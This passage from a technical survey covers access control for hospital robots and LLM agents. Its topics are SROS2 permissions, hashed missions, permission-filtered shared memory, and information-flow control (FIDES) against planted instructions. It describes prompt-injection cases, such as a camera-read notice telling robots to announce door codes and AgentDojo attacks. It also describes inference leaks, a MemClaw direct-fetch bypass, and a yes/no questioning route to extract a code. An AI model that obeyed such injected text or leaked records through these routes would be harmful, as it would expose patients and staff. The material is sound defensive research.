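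The explicit denial of the camera protects against a later mistake, even though anything the file doesn't allow is already forbidden. If an engineer adds a wildcard rule, such as `subscribe="ALLOW"` for every topic, the denial still takes precedence.

Engineers often run several nodes in one process to save time, and those nodes then share one enclave. Suppose the hospital runs navigation in the same process as a program that reads the camera to recognise door signs. Navigation then gains access to the camera unless a profile explicitly denies it. But a denial in any profile applies to the whole enclave, so the sign reader would lose access too. The only real solution is to run the two programs in separate processes.

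SROS2 can also generate a policy by recording which topics each node uses on a running robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that this snapshot easily misses brief events such as service requests, so engineers have to test the policy, look for refusals in the log and add the missing permissions. If navigation happened to subscribe to the camera during the recording, the policy also allows that, and the log will show no refusal to reveal the unneeded permission.

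### Weaknesses found in 2022, and what has changed

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, built a formal model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate and had a program search it for states that break six security requirements. They assumed that the operator had configured everything correctly and that an attacker controlled one robot in the fleet. They found four weaknesses in all three ROS 2 releases they examined:

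- A robot can go on using an old permissions file after the operator has issued a stricter one, because the old signature is still valid.
- New permissions take effect only when a node restarts its publishing or subscription, and a compromised robot can put this off indefinitely.
- The default settings sign part of each message without encrypting it, which reveals who publishes and subscribes to what.
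- Permissions files are stored as readable text, and those in several official example projects also describe the permissions of other nodes.

The first two matter most for a robot whose permissions change with each task. In a simulated airport, Deng and colleagues showed that a cleaning robot could keep its permissions from every area it had cleaned, including control of the automatic doors. A hospital robot that once had a good reason to read the ward camera could likewise keep reading it after that reason no longer applied.

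ROS 2 has since gained a partial remedy, described in *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* (Cabral Berenfus, 2022). From the Humble release of May 2022, an enclave can include a certificate revocation list, which names unexpired certificates that are no longer trusted. Deng and colleagues note that revocation is manual and that a complete, automated solution was still missing. The list also revokes certificates rather than the old permissions files that cause the problem. An operator who narrows a robot's permissions would have to revoke its certificate and probably issue the next one under a new name, since a permissions file identifies its holder by name. Short validity periods should also help, but the example file in the ROS 2 documentation is valid for ten years.

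It is unclear whether later releases have fixed the rest. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) still lists the first three among the weaknesses of SROS2. According to ROS Index's *sros2* (2026), the February 2026 update of the SROS2 package for Humble only adds a missing test dependency. An operator can probably close the two information leaks without a new release by encrypting the parts of messages that SROS2 only signs and by giving each robot a file containing only its own permissions. Even then, an eavesdropper can guess who subscribes to a topic from the timing and size of encrypted packets, because DDS sends the same message to each subscriber separately and almost simultaneously.

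Many teams don't use SROS2 at all. According to the 2026 survey, this is because of the effort of configuring it and managing certificates. In an earlier survey that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, 73% of respondents thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% said their organisations had invested anything.

### What encryption costs

The most recent measurements are of DDS without ROS 2. *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026), a study of farm machinery, found that encryption cut maximum throughput by about 74% with one receiver and 62% with two. These figures are for "best-effort" delivery, in which the sender doesn't resend lost messages. Signing without encryption reduced throughput by about as much. The main limit was the computers' processing speed, since the network had spare capacity. An earlier test of ROS 2 itself,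 which the farm study cites, found a 60.1% reduction for messages of 0.25 megabytes.

These reductions are probably less serious than they sound, because they apply to the fastest possible rate, and a laser scanner that publishes ten times a second is far below it. The scanner's data would still arrive, with some extra processor load and delay. High-resolution video could come closer to the limit. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) reports that on a wired network, security increased the delay mainly for small messages, most noticeably at 32 bytes, because encryption and integrity checks add a fixed overhead to each message.

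### What a topic rule cannot express

In White and Fazzari's format, a rule about reading a stream consists of a topic name and the word ALLOW or DENY. Such rules are too coarse for a hospital in several ways.

The camera topic carries every frame, whoever is in it, so a rule can't allow pictures of an empty corridor and forbid pictures of a particular patient. A rule also can't take account of what a program will use the data for. The navigation program might need the camera for a few seconds to get around a bed, but the same permission would let it receive images of the ward all afternoon. A permissions file has start and end dates but no field for the current mission, so it can't express the attribute-based rule for door codes that applied only while a delivery was active. A robot that may read a topic also receives every message on it in full, including any sentence about a patient.

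Humble introduced content-filtered topics, which let a subscriber avoid receiving messages it doesn't need. They don't restrict what the subscriber may request, because the subscriber chooses the filter.

Engineers can partly solve this by creating narrower topics. A small program could use the ward camera's video to locate obstacles and publish only their positions to `/obstacles`. The navigation program would have permission to read that topic and would never receive images of faces. However, the hospital would have to trust the small program with all the video, and engineers would have to write a separate program for each kind of restriction. Topic rules also don't control what happens to data after delivery. If an authorised program saves a frame to the shared memory or forwards it, only permissions on the stored record or a label that travels with the data can protect it.

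### Missions written as hashes

Topic rules keep data from programs that don't need it, but a robot on a mission normally holds all of its instructions, so someone who steals the robot can read them. In *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms*, Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) tried giving robots a mission they can check but can't read in advance.

In their introductory example, a group of robots must push block 1 to an assembly area, put block 2 on top, check that a bridge is down and push the tower across. For each operation the operator hashes what the robot should sense ("block 1") and what it should do ("push"), then hashes the two results together:

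L₁ = H(H("block 1"), H("push"))

The operator combines the four operations in pairs until a single hash remains:

N₁₂ = H(L₁, L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄), root = H(N₁₂, N₃₄)

This structure is a Merkle tree, and every robot receives a copy. A robot that comes across a block hashes what it senses together with each action it can perform. If a result equals L₁, the robot has found the first operation and pushes the block. To prove this to another robot, it sends the hashes of "block 1" and "push" together with L₂ and N₃₄. The other robot calculates L₁, N₁₂ and the root from these and compares the root with its own copy. If the roots match, it can move on to the second operation without receiving the first in plain text.

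A proof for a mission of m operations contains log₂(m) + 2 hashes when m is a power of two. With 32-byte hashes, the proof above takes 128 bytes.

Castelló Ferrer and colleagues tested the method with e-pucks, robots 7 centimetres wide. In one task, up to 16 robots had to deliver colours to a target in a secret order of up to eight steps, and every run finished within the time limit. In another, between 16 and 28 robots arranged themselves into the walls of a maze. The largest group exchanged about 70 kilobytes in total. To estimate the memory and computing time that longer missions would need, they encoded the assembly of a 7,541-piece Lego spaceship. The tree occupied 235 kilobytes and took 0.35 seconds to generate on the robot's own computer, and creating or checking a proof took about 2 milliseconds.

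The operator has to fix the whole sequence beforehand, so if a nurse station closed, the operator would need a new tree and a trusted way to distribute its root. A valid proof also shows only that the robot had the right inputs, not that it carried out the operation. A robot that recognised block 1 could send the proof and leave the block where it was. Castelló Ferrer and colleagues suggest using other robots as validators, much as ADF-EA requires a reading from a sensor separate from the heater.

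### One step through an encoded map

Peña Queralta, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots*, replace the fixed sequence with a graph of hashes, so that a mission can have several valid routes. Their example is a map. Each landmark has a hash of its type and coordinates, and each path from it has a hash that also includes the direction of travel:

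landmark = H(type, x, y, z)

path = H(type, x, y, z, direction)

Suppose the hospital robot detects a doorway and estimates its position as x = 12.3 and y = 4.1 metres. The robot hashes "doorway" with these coordinates and finds no match in its list. It then tries neighbouring points on a 10-centimetre grid, spiralling outwards to half a metre, making at most 121 attempts. The hash for x = 12.4 and y = 4.0 matches. The robot now knows its position more accurately and has some evidence that its sensors work. Next it hashes the doorway with one direction after another until 90° matches a path, and drives that way. If its wheel sensors had drifted by more than half a metre, it would have found no match and couldn't have decoded the next instruction.

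In a simulated building 40 metres square, searching for a match took on average about a hundredth of the time needed to extract landmarks from the laser data. When four robots explored the building together, each saw between 23% and 41% of it, so capturing one robot would not have revealed the whole map. Peña Queralta and colleagues also drove a robot through a real office with 23 printed QR codes as landmarks. The robot used 17 of them, and its position error never exceeded 41.3 centimetres.

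Secrecy is the weaker part of the design, because anyone with the list of hashes and the encoding method can make the same guesses as the robot. The simulated building has 160,000 grid points and three types of landmark, so there are 480,000 possible hashes. At the reported speed of 500 nanoseconds per hash, a laptop could try them all in about a quarter of a second. Including the orientation of each landmark to the nearest degree would raise this to about a minute and a half. The colours in the swarm experiment should be even easier to guess.

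Peña Queralta and colleagues mention bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function that takes about 300 milliseconds per hash. It would lengthen the simpler attack to 40 hours, but the robot could then spend 36 seconds at a doorway trying its 121 positions. They also mention a better option, which is to include in the hash a value that the controller sends only when the robot needs it. They point out that brute-force guessing requires access to the robot or its software, which gives some protection against an eavesdropper but hardly any against a thief. An attacker could also replay recorded instructions without decoding them, unless the hash includes the time.

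Neither group used a language-model planner, which would work poorly with encoded missions. It couldn't plan a delivery from hashes it can't read, and SafeGate couldn't check an unreadable command for hazards. The hospital could encode only the details the planner doesn't need, such as the name of the patient who will receive P1, but it would be simpler not to send the robot the name.

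## Deciding which shared memories a robot may retrieve

A hospital can leave a patient's name out of a delivery robot's mission, but the robot may still find the name in the memory it shares with other robots and staff. Topic permissions don't cover stored records, so the memory store needs its own check on every retrieval.

### What the robots pool

The shared map of Zhou and colleagues, which lets one robot fetch a mug that another has found, has layers for floors, rooms, views and objects. Each view record links a robot's position to what its camera captured from there, which in a hospital could include pictures of patients in bed. A second part of the memory keeps the history of tasks. It records what a person asked for, how they answered the robot's clarifying questions, which steps failed and what the robot tried next. In a hospital, this history could include a nurse's explanation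 of why a patient needs P1 urgently.

Zhou and colleagues describe no way to authenticate a robot that queries the shared memory and no rule about which records it may read. In the system as described, a plan for any robot can draw on everything that any other robot has stored. That is workable for a few research robots in test apartments, but not on a hospital ward. Each record is tagged with the place, the time and the reporting robot, and these tags would be a good starting point for permissions.

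Most designs for restricting shared memory come from work on software assistants, so a hospital would have to adapt them.

### One retrieval, step by step

Suppose robot R1 is on its way to Station 101 with package P1, and its planner searches the store for "Station 101". A controlled retrieval could take six steps:

1. The store authenticates R1. It has to work out the identity from R1's credential, because R1 could put any name in the request. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a memory service, MemClaw, that looks up which agent holds the key and discards any identity the caller supplies.
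2. The store establishes for whom and for what task R1 is asking. It should take both from the signed mission token, since a manipulated planner could claim to be on some other errand. It also needs to know who will see or hear the result. If R1 is about to answer a question in front of a nurse and a visitor, both of them count.
3. The store computes the set of permitted records, {d : R(p, d, c) = 1}. Here R is the read-permission function from the first section, p is the requester and c is the context from step 2. If the store can't establish the context, it fails closed and permits only public records.
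4. The store searches within that set.
5. It returns the best matches to the planner.
6. It logs the requester, the mission, the time and the identifiers of the records it returned. The log should leave out their text, or it would need the same permissions as the records themselves.

Many search programs reverse steps 3 and 4 because it is easy to add a filter to the end of an existing search.

### Three forbidden hits out of five

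Say the planner asks for five results, and the store ranks its records about Station 101 like this:

| Rank | Record | May R1 read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnosis of a patient at Station 101 | No |
| 2 | Corridor map around Station 101 | Yes |
| 3 | Note on a patient's medication | No |
| 4 | Wet floor outside Station 101 | Yes |
| 5 | Visiting arrangements for a patient's family | No |
| 6 | Height of the delivery shelf at Station 101 | Yes |
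| 7 | Bed parked across the side entrance | Yes |
| 8 | Nearest charging point | Yes |

A store that ranks records before filtering them takes records 1 to 5, removes the three forbidden ones and returns the map and the wet-floor warning. R1 doesn't learn how high the shelf is or that a bed blocks the side entrance, although it is allowed to read both records. A store that filters first returns records 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8.

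The short result also leaks information. The planner asked for five records and received two, so whoever controls the planner can infer that three more closely matching records exist. One gap reveals little, but an attacker can vary the query. If "Station 101 tuberculosis" returns nothing and "Station 101 broken leg" returns four records, the attacker has learned something about the patients there without reading any notes.

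The usual remedy is to rank more records, say 20, remove the forbidden ones, and return the first five that remain. The planner then receives fewer than five only if more than 15 of the 20 are forbidden. A search for a patient's name could easily return that many forbidden records in a store with thousands of patient notes.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) compared several methods on 10,000 computer-generated histories. In each history, an assistant talks to several people, separately and in groups, and later has to find facts for some of them. The middle column gives the share of records that were both needed and permitted that appeared among the first five results. The last column gives the share of model calls in which the text assembled for the model included a forbidden record.

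| Method | Permitted records found | Calls with a forbidden record |
|---|---|---|
| No permissions | 67.4% | 82% |
| A separate memory for each conversation | 74.0% | 0% |
| Rank 20 records, then filter | 97.2% | 0% |
| Filter, then rank | 97.2% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the filter uses the same labels as the test to decide what is forbidden. The middle column is more informative. It shows that, at least on this material, permissions helped the search find more of the useful records, because without them facts about other people took up places in the results. For one type of question, search without permissions found 97.4% of the needed records when there were no such facts and 61.6% when there were eight.

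The two filtering methods tied because eight facts about other people can't fill a window of 20. The test shows that a large window is enough when there are few forbidden records, but it provides no evidence about the hospital search for a patient's name.

Liu also hoped to show that filtering prevents answers about the wrong person, which might lead a delivery robot to bring the wrong patient's medicine. Such errors occurred in 7 of 9,984 answers without permissions and in none with them, too few for the planned statistical test to confirm a difference.

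Filtering first still leaks a little information. The search program in these tests gives more weight to words that are rare in the store, and it counts words across all records, including forbidden ones. A hundred new forbidden notes mentioning tuberculosis would lower the weight of that word and could change the order of the records R1 may read. Liu's guarantee does not cover this leak, and preventing it would require separate word counts for each audience.

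Speed may be a bigger obstacle for robots. Large stores generally use approximate indexes, which save time by not comparing the query with every record, but Liu notes that permission filters can make these indexes miss relevant records. The tests avoided this by checking every candidate. The store held 134 records, and a robot fleet could record that many objects in one corridor. Retrieval took a median of 575 to 815 milliseconds, depending on the version, on a laptop that was also doing other work.

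### Permissions from graphs and scopes

Someone has to decide who may read each record before a store can filter them. In Collaborative Memory, which Rezazadeh and colleagues published in 2025, the operator sets these permissions in access graphs, which can change over time. As Liu describes the system, each memory carries information about its origin, and read policies give every user or agent a filtered view. Margalit and colleagues add that the origin information can't change later. If a hospital removed R1's connection to the storerooms from such a graph, R1's next search would presumably leave out their door codes without anyone having to edit the records.

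MemClaw instead stores a scope with each record when an agent writes it. The scope can be one agent, a team, the whole organisation, or a restricted group that a policy defines. MemClaw calls a team a fleet. A hospital could, for example, put its delivery robots in one fleet and its cleaning robots in another. Each agent also has a trust level. At level 1 it can write to its own fleet's memory, at level 2 it can also read other fleets' memory, and at level 3 it can write there too. Moving a record to another agent requires level 3. Margalit and colleagues argue that this is too strict for two agents in one fleet, which may need to pass records to each other in ordinary work.

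A test of the live service used four fleets of six agents. The first agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself, and all 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 192 searches, 164 should have failed, but 72 of these returned the secret. Four of the 28 searches that should have succeeded found nothing.

The number 72 is exactly four secrets times the 18 agents outside each fleet, which suggests that some secrets always leaked to other fleets and others never did. These searches all used an organisation-wide key and named the fleet only as a filter, so they don't show what a robot with its own key would have found. In another test of the same service, 80 searches from outside the fleet found none of its facts. It is unclear why the two results differ.

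### A second door without a guard

Another failure involved fetching a MemClaw record directly by its identifier, without a search. The service looked up the caller's identity on this route too, but then checked only whether the caller belonged to the right organisation. An agent at trust level 1 could therefore read another fleet's record, which the trust levels were supposed to prevent.

Identifiers are easy to find in the logs from step 6 and in records that include the identifier of the record they came from. A cleaning robot that found a patient note's identifier in a log could have fetched the note, however carefully the search program filtered its results.

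Margalit and colleagues disclosed the gap, and the service received a fix the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to fetch another fleet's record failed, and all 36 by level 2 agents succeeded. The service now answers a refused request with "not found", as it does for a record that doesn't exist, which avoids the kind of disclosure that the short search result caused. The repeat test covered only direct fetches, so the 72 leaks in search remain unexplained.

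The same group built both the service and the test, though it reports the failures prominently. The flaw clearly breaches Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked. A robot memory probably has more routes that could bypass a check than a text store does. In the layered map of Zhou and colleagues, a planner can go from a room to its views and from a view to the objects visible in it. Filtering the pictures of Room 12 would achieve little if the object layer still listed an infusion pump and a wheelchair there.

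### Audiences made of the people present

Liu derives permissions from a record's audience, which includes the people who were present when the assistant learned the information. The design is for a personal assistant with one owner, who belongs to every audience. A hospital has no single person who may read everything, so in this example the ward takes the owner's place. If nurse Amir tells the robot, in front of the porter Bea, that the shelf at Station 101 is broken, the record's audience is {ward, Amir, Bea}.

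Someone with the authority to do so can add a grant, which is a further audience for that one record. The store admits record d to a conversation with viewers V if the record is current and

V ⊆ A for at least one A among the original audience and the grants

Each viewer must belong to the same set A. Suppose the ward grants the record to the pharmacist Chloe, which adds the audience {ward, Chloe}:

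| Who is with the robot | Audience that contains them all | Does the planner receive the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Bea | Original | Yes |
| Chloe | Grant | Yes |
| Bea and Chloe | None | No |
| Bea and someone the robot can't identify | None | No, it receives only public records |

In the third row, the store withholds the record from the two women together, although each may read it separately. It doesn't combine their separate permissions, because nobody has approved showing the record to both at once. This matters for a remark that someone was willing to repeat to each of two people but not in front of both. For a broken shelf, the restriction is just a nuisance, and the ward would do better to make the record public.

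The rule lets Bea read the record at any time and for any reason. Limiting R1 to reading a door code only during its current delivery would also require an attribute-based condition.

The fourth row is a serious problem for robots. Liu identifies people by email address, work account or phone number, all of which arrive with the message. A robot in a corridor would have to recognise everyone within earshot. Liu tested what happens when evidence about identity is missing, forged or contradictory. A policy that favoured access when identity was uncertain exposed forbidden records on 11 of 13 occasions. Three cautious policies exposed none, but withheld records on 11 to 27 of the 43 occasions when the person was entitled to them. On a busy ward, a cautious robot might have access only to public records for most of the day. Those would be enough for driving if the maps are public, but not for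 answering a nurse's question.

Who was present is also a poor guide to who needs the data the robot's own sensors record. If a robot maps an empty corridor at night, only the owner could read the map unless someone marked it public. If it photographs a patient, any visitor who happened to be standing by the bed could view the picture.

### Valid for whom, and open to whom

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, separate two reasons for keeping a record from someone. A record e has a group G(e) for which it is valid and a group D(e) that may learn it without exposing the person it came from. Its audience has to lie within both:

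Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

A note that R1 must grip glossy cardboard with extra force is not confidential, so D includes every robot. G includes only robots with the same gripper, because a stronger robot that followed the advice might crush the package. A note that the patient in Room 12 panics when a robot approaches quickly is valid for every robot on the ward, but D may include only the ward's nurses and the one robot that serves the room. The store would withhold the first note from robots with other grippers because it does not apply to them, and the second from the ward's other robots because they are not permitted to read it. Replacing a robot's gripper should change only the first decision.

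In the MIXUA system, language models write notes about completed tasks and assign each note to one of four scopes: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. A writing model could put a private fact in the wrong scope, so MIXUA divides the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part and gives them to separate writers. It allows notes from the protected part only into the memory of the user they came from, whatever scope the writer would have chosen.

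Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA with five simulated users and seven software agents on programming and spreadsheet tasks. In the third round, the agents solved 72.0% of tasks without any memory, 85.5% with one memory shared by everyone, and 89.8% with the four scopes and a regular review of where notes belonged. This supports the idea that sorting records by audience can improve task performance as well as privacy.

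At most 0.02% of the privacy checks found a planted private fact in a scope where it didn't belong. But the agents using MIXUA opened a file containing such facts in only 11% to 26% of attempts, which means many of the facts could not have reached the memory. Users' preferences about documents leaked more often. Depending on the version, 0.9% to 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in another user's memory.

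### Withdrawing a permission or deleting a record

Withdrawing a permission is simple if the store checks permissions at every retrieval. Liu's design removes a grant by deleting one entry, which took about half a millisecond. The store repeats all its checks before each call to the model, including retries, so the next call leaves out the record the grant covered. A call already running continues with the old permissions.

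This partly solves the earlier problem of the door code staying in the planner's working text after revocation. If that text is rebuilt for each call and the code comes only from the store, the next call won't contain it. But the planner may have copied the code into its own plan or messages, and R1 may keep a copy on board for places without a network connection. These copies need an expiry time because the store can't delete them.

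Deleting a record must cover more than withdrawing a permission does, because the search index contains the record's words, copies may exist for other audiences, and summaries may repeat its content. Liu marks a deleted record as no longer current, which automatically does the same to everything computed from it. The index may still contain the words, but the check keeps the record away from the planner. The record can no longer be read through the store, but it is not erased, so someone who stole the disk could still recover it. Liu excludes physical erasure from the guarantee and evaluated revocation and deletion only by timing some of the operations. Liu cites 2026 work by Chen and colleagues that found traces of deleted data in records made from it.

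A store can find those records only if it tracks where each one came from. Margalit and colleagues tested this in MemClaw with 50 chains of four records, each linked to the one before it, and MemClaw reconstructed all 50 with the correct writers. These links lead from a summary back to its source, but a program that deletes a source needs to find every summary made from it, which requires an index of the reversed links. Margalit and colleagues didn't test deletion.

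Replacing a record can also go wrong. When a new record contradicts an old one, MemClaw marks the old one as outdated, and in the tests this worked in all 90 cases in which both records had been stored. But before looking for contradictions, the service rejects records that seem to be duplicates, and it rejected 206 of 400 in this test. Some of these rejections happened only because the test sentences were too similar to each other, but the same problem could occur in real use. For example, "The code for Storeroom 4 is 4471" and "The code for Storeroom 4 is 9023" differ only in their last four digits, so the service might reject the second as a duplicate and go on giving robots the old code.

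Otherwise, updates spread quickly. When the service was set to finish all processing before confirming a write, agents in the same fleet could find a new record after a median of 0.83 seconds. But the write itself took a median of 1.8 seconds, and when many agents wrote at once, the slowest 1% of writes took more than 19 seconds. The service also accepts only ten writes a second from each organisation, a limit that a few robots could exceed by recording everything their cameras detect.

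### Telling the model to keep quiet

A hospital could avoid this work by giving the planner every record and instructing it to reveal only what the listener is allowed to know. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models do this. The benchmark has 91 long conversations in medical, office, education and household settings, with 2,218 test questions asked at points the system can't predict. It tests text assistants, not physical robots.

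Each conversation involves about 13 people on average, who tell the assistant things, correct earlier statements, change who may know what, and ask it to forget. The questions then test three abilities. Some come from a person who is entitled to a full answer. Others come from someone who may receive only part of the information or none of it. The rest try to recover something that a person has asked the assistant to delete. With U as the share of useful answers, A as the share of access violations and F as the share of forgetting failures, the overall score is

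score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

so a system can't make up for leaks by being helpful, or for useless answers by being discreet. The household part has 23 conversations and 184 questions of each kind. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4 as the language model. The last column adds the overall score in the medical part, which is closer to the hospital example.

| System | Useful answers | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Household score | Medical score |
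|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation given to the model | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0 | 80.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 51.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 36.9 | 44.7 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 39.1% | 14.7% | 14.1% | 28.7 | 31.8 |
| A-Mem | 51.1% | 20.1% | 10.9% | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| ReMem-I | 32.6% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| ReMem-S | 31.6% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 21.0 | 36.4 |

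A-Mem, Mem0 and the two versions of ReMem are ready-made memory systems that organise what they store in their own ways. None of them beat the simplest method, which gives the model everything along with the asker's identity and the access rules. That method still failed on about 31 of the 184 household questions about access. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it reached the best household score of any combination, 68.5, but its violation rate was 17.9%.

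These rates somewhat overstate how much the assistants gave away, because they also count responses that reveal nothing but are the wrong kind, such as claiming to have no memory of a fact instead of refusing to share it. An assistant can also reveal information while appearing to withhold it. In one medical test with the older GPT-4o mini, a relative asked whether a chart was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. A-Mem marked its reply as redacted but confirmed that the chart was about the infection.

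Better models may not solve this. With the whole conversation as input, GPT-4o mini had a lower household violation rate (9.8%) than GPT-5.4, but it gave useful answers to only 35.3% of legitimate questions. In the medical part, GPT-5.4 did better on both measures.

Giving the model everything would also be harder for a robot. By the benchmark's averages, a household conversation contains about 5,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which any current model can read at once. A store with months of observations from several robots would be far larger, so the planner would have to use retrieval, which scored much worse on this benchmark.

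Liu found that permissions did not make answers less useful, but in the third row of the table, adding access rules to retrieval lowered useful answers from 51.1% to 39.1% and reduced violations only from 19.0% to 14.7%. The results probably differ mainly because of the labels. Every record in Liu's histories has an exact audience, while the benchmark's rules come from roles, relationships and remarks during the conversation, and the system has to work out what they mean for each fact. Liu also tried to use the benchmark, but none of its 2,218 questions came with the audience labels that the method needs, so the two approaches have not been compared on the same questions.

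If the store withholds a record, no forged notice or clever question can make the planner reveal it, because the planner never received it. Errors can still occur in labels, identities and forgotten routes, such as the direct fetch in MemClaw, but engineers can find and fix these one at a time. If the system instead relies on a model's instructions to protect records, and the model sometimes fails to follow them, engineers have no single line of code to correct.

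On the other hand, a model can make distinctions within a record, while a label applies to the whole record. In one of the medical conversations, a relative is allowed to know when an appointment is but not the laboratory results. A store could enforce this only if someone had saved the two facts as separate records. It is sensible to have the store limit which records the model can retrieve, and to use instructions for finer distinctions within those records, where a mistake does less harm.

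A robot's movements may reveal private information even if the robot says nothing. If the planner has read that a patient is infectious, it might steer R1 in a wide curve around that patient's bed, and a visitor could guess why.

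## Controlling where data goes after it is read

A robot that is allowed to read a door code can then tell it to a visitor or copy it into a delivery report that anyone may open. The retrieval check correctly released the code, because the robot needed it. An action check may also allow the disclosure, since speaking and writing reports are ordinary parts of a delivery. To prevent it, the software has to track which data each output was made from and check whether the recipients may see that data.

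### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each item of data and gives anything computed from that item a label at least as strict. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents in a system called FIDES.

In FIDES, a confidentiality label can list everyone who may read an item. Suppose A, B and C may read one note, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both notes may go only to people on both lists:

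{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A has no right to the second note and D has no right to the first, so neither may receive the summary.

An integrity label marks an item as trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A finer version lists everyone who could have written the data. These lists grow when items are combined, because anyone who could have changed either note could have influenced the summary:

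{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Unlike AuthGuard-R's provenance labels, which protect particular fields of a mission, these labels also cover the planner's working text and anything the planner writes from it.

### From the door code to a blocked sentence

FIDES gives the planner's working text, or context, a single label that combines the labels of everything in it. A language model mixes its inputs in ways that are hard to trace, so the model's output receives the label of the whole context. Before a tool runs, FIDES applies two rules:

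- A consequential call, such as opening a door, must come from a trusted context.
- If a call sends data with permitted readers S over a channel that the people in R can observe, then R ⊆ S must hold.

Suppose robot R1 needs the code for a door on its way to Station 101. The code's permitted readers are K = {R1, door controller, security desk}.

| Event | Context label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
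| The operator requests the delivery | Trusted, open to everyone | |
| The memory store returns the code, labelled trusted and open to K | Trusted, open to K | |
| The planner proposes sending the code to the door controller | Trusted, open to K | Runs, because the controller belongs to K |
| The camera reads a notice telling robots to announce door codes | Untrusted, open to K | |
| The planner proposes speaking the code in the corridor | Untrusted, open to K | Stopped, because visitors aren't in K and the context is untrusted |

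The second rule would stop the announcement even if the notice were genuine. It would also stop the planner from writing the code to a public record. The planner could still save the code in a record restricted to K. The label would be stored with the code, so the same limits would apply when another robot retrieved the record.

FIDES normally checks only tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat queries to the language model and replies to the user as harmless, but note that the check can be moved earlier. A hospital would probably have to move it. If the model runs on another company's server, sending it the planner's context also sends the code out of the building. Everyone nearby may also be able to hear a robot's reply to its user.

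### One item blocks everything after it

After reading the notice, R1 can't say "Please let me pass", because that sentence also comes from a context that only K may read. It can't open the next door either, because the context is now untrusted. This is over-restriction, where one sensitive or untrusted item limits every later action, even unrelated ones. A robot whose planner reads camera text would probably have an untrusted context within minutes of leaving the pharmacy.

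Costa and colleagues measured how controlling data flow affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of software-assistant tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack. The plain planner puts every tool result directly into its context.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
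|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, without label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks cut the plain planner's average, with the four areas weighted equally, from 84% to 42%. FIDES recovered part of this loss, reaching 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the plain planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Travel was an exception because the checks rarely hindered the plain planner there, as most travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context.

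Without checks, 152 planted attacks succeeded against the plain planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted 20 successes against the plain planner and 3 against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues dismissed these after inspecting them. In some cases, the checks had blocked the attack. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the wording of a text. Changed wording could still matter in a hospital if the text told a nurse which patient P1 was for.

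The figure of zero is weaker evidence than it looks because Costa and colleagues used the benchmark's own attacks to label the data, marking a field as untrusted if any attack used it. A hospital couldn't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

### Keeping values out of the planner's context

FIDES avoids much of the over-restriction by hiding values from the planner. When a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then call `open_door(code=#door_code_1)`, and FIDES substitutes the real code just before the call runs. The code keeps its label, so the check still blocks `speak(#door_code_1)`. The planner's context stays readable by everyone, so R1 can still ask people to let it pass.

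In the tests, FIDES hid values only to keep the context trusted, not to keep it open to more readers. The results therefore support hiding as a remedy for untrusted data, but provide little evidence of how well it works for secrets.

Hiding a value is enough when the planner only has to pass it on. If the planner's task depends on what the value means, FIDES can give the value to a second, isolated language model. This model might summarise a maintenance note, and FIDES would store the summary in another variable with the note's label. The isolated model has no tools, so a malicious note can't make it open a door, but the note can still cause a false summary.

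Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the isolated model's answer. For example, R1 may need to know whether a notice says that Station 101 has closed. FIDES can require the isolated model to answer only yes or no, and then show that answer to the planner. Because the planner sees only a yes or a no, the notice can't give it new instructions. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but left it out of their main tests.

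One bit of influence can still do harm. If "yes" sends the medicine to Station 103, the person who forged the notice has succeeded. Letting "yes" trigger only a call to the operator would be safer.

### Approved release

Showing the planner a yes-or-no answer from a restricted source is a small example of approved release, in which someone with authority relaxes a label for a stated purpose. The security desk might allow R1 to tell a visitor whether a door has a code, but not what the code is.

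Several permitted answers can together reveal a secret. Suppose the policy releases any yes-or-no answer about a four-digit code. Each answer can halve the number of codes that remain, starting with "Is it above 4999?", so 14 questions are enough to find the code among 10,000 possibilities (2¹⁴ = 16,384). FIDES gives two combined yes-or-no answers the same label as one, so the labels alone wouldn't show how much had been released. A release rule for secrets should therefore also limit the number of answers.

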